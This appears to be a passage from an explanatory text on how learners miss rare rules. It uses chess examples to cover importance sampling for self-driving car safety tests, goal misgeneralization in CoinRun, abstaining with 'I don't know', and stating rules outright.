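DAgger can reveal a missing rule if the master happens to use it. A pupil who has never heard of en passant will sometimes reach a position that allows the capture, and the master may name it as the right move. But if the pupil believes that castling through check is legal, nobody will discover the mistake until the pupil tries it or someone asks.

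### Making rare cases common

Someone who already knows which cases are rare can put more of them in the sample. When the purpose is to measure how often something goes wrong, the tester then has to correct for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of a case and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, each failure counts with the weight

p(x) / q(x).

Importance sampling means testing rare cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. Suppose that one drive in 10,000 involves another car cutting in dangerously, and that a self-driving car crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 drives, so a simulation of 10,000 ordinary drives has about a 90% chance of containing no crash.

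Now suppose that the tester makes half of the simulated drives dangerous. Each dangerous drive gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of the 10,000 drives end in a crash, so the estimated rate is

500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. Ordinary sampling would take about 53 million drives to do as well.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly behave like ordinary human drivers, but at selected moments one of them does something dangerous. A learning program chooses those moments, and it trains only on the parts of the driving that affect safety. The researchers also tested a real automated car on a track, adding the simulated traffic to what its software perceived. The weights let the method estimate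 the crash rate in normal traffic with between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving.

The calculation above worked because the tester knew that cutting in was the danger. Suppose the car also fails to notice people lying in the road. The tester has counted such drives as ordinary, and ordinary drives now make up half of the simulation instead of nearly all of it, so this fault is less likely to show up than before. If it does show up, one crash in an ordinary drive has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimated crash rate some 20 times higher than the estimate from all 500 dangerous crashes together. If the simulator can't produce a person lying in the road, q is zero, no weight can correct for that, and the estimate is too low without any sign of trouble. Similarly, KataGo's developers could add ring positions to its training only after an attacker had shown that rings were a problem.

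A few varied cases can help a learner a lot once somebody knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. After training with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, the agent ignored it far less often.

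Two per cent of many thousands of levels is still a lot, and each of those levels counted against "go to the end". But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. A designer who hadn't noticed that the coin was always on the right might have varied the background colour instead, and training would not have distinguished the two goals, however many levels the agent played.

### Saying "I don't know"

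A learner that can't get the missing cases may still be able to recognise them. The version-space learner described earlier does this by answering only when all the candidates that still fit give the same answer. The drawback is that it leaves some cases unanswered, and the share it leaves depends heavily on the list of candidates.

That share can be small. In chess, a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose the watcher knows that there is some such limit but not what it is, and has seen an arbiter refuse a claim at 43 moves and accept one at 57. The watcher can answer for anything up to 43 and from 57 upwards, and says "I don't know" in between. A new claim falls in the gap only if it is closer to the limit than every earlier claim on its side. Among n + 1 random claims, at most two can be in that position, so the expected share of unanswered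 cases is at most

2 / (n + 1).

After 99 claims, that is 2%.

At the other extreme, the learner may allow that any single case could be an exception. Then, as with the oatmeal rules, it can't answer for any case it hasn't seen, and the share of cases it leaves unanswered is the missing mass. In chess, that would make it nearly useless, since new games soon depart from those on record.

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that is told the right answer whenever it says "I don't know". Each answer rules out at least one candidate rule, so with |H| candidates the learner says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. That is a good guarantee for a short list, but the castling list of 206 trillion rules includes about a billion that each accept only one exact combination of all 30 features. A learner that must never be wrong may have to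 say "I don't know" about a billion times to rule these out, whereas a learner that accepts a 5% error needs 752 examples.

Shortening the list reduces the number of unanswered cases but risks leaving out the correct candidate. If none of the watcher's candidates allows en passant, the capture is illegal under all of them, and the watcher gives the wrong answer instead of leaving the case unanswered. A neural network that reports its own confidence doesn't offer even the conditional guarantee, because that confidence was also learned from the sample. KataGo's misplaced confidence in its rings is an example.

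### Stating the rule

Promotion to a bishop makes a convenient test case, because each method needs something different to reveal it:

| Method | What it takes to learn that a pawn may become a bishop |
|---|---|
| Watching Lichess games | About 6,400 games for a 95% chance |
| Membership query | One question, if the learner thinks of it |
| Equivalence query | Someone who can check the whole rulebook, once for each error |
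| Teacher | One example, from someone who knows what the pupil lacks |
| Exploring | One attempt, in a game that rejects illegal moves |
| Oversampling | Games chosen for their promotions, by someone who suspects that these matter |
| Abstaining | Nothing, but the question stays open |
| Stating the rule | One sentence |

A sentence can also state the limits of a rule, which examples convey badly. The phrase "only on the very next move" specifies how long the right to capture en passant lasts, which a learner could never establish from legal games alone. The sentence "There are no other exceptions" replaces the 2^k examples that a teacher would otherwise need. Stating the tiebreak in words worked for Aguilar Martín's models where dozens of examples had failed.

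But someone has to know the rule and notice that the learner lacks it. An incomplete statement of the rule can also do harm. When a description left out the tiebreak, those same models may have relied on the description over examples that contradicted it.

The learner must also be able to use the sentence. A language model can read one and a programmer can turn one into code, but a network trained only on games cannot take a sentence as input. David Wu could explain KataGo's trouble with rings in a paragraph that any Go player can understand, but the developers could teach the network only by example.
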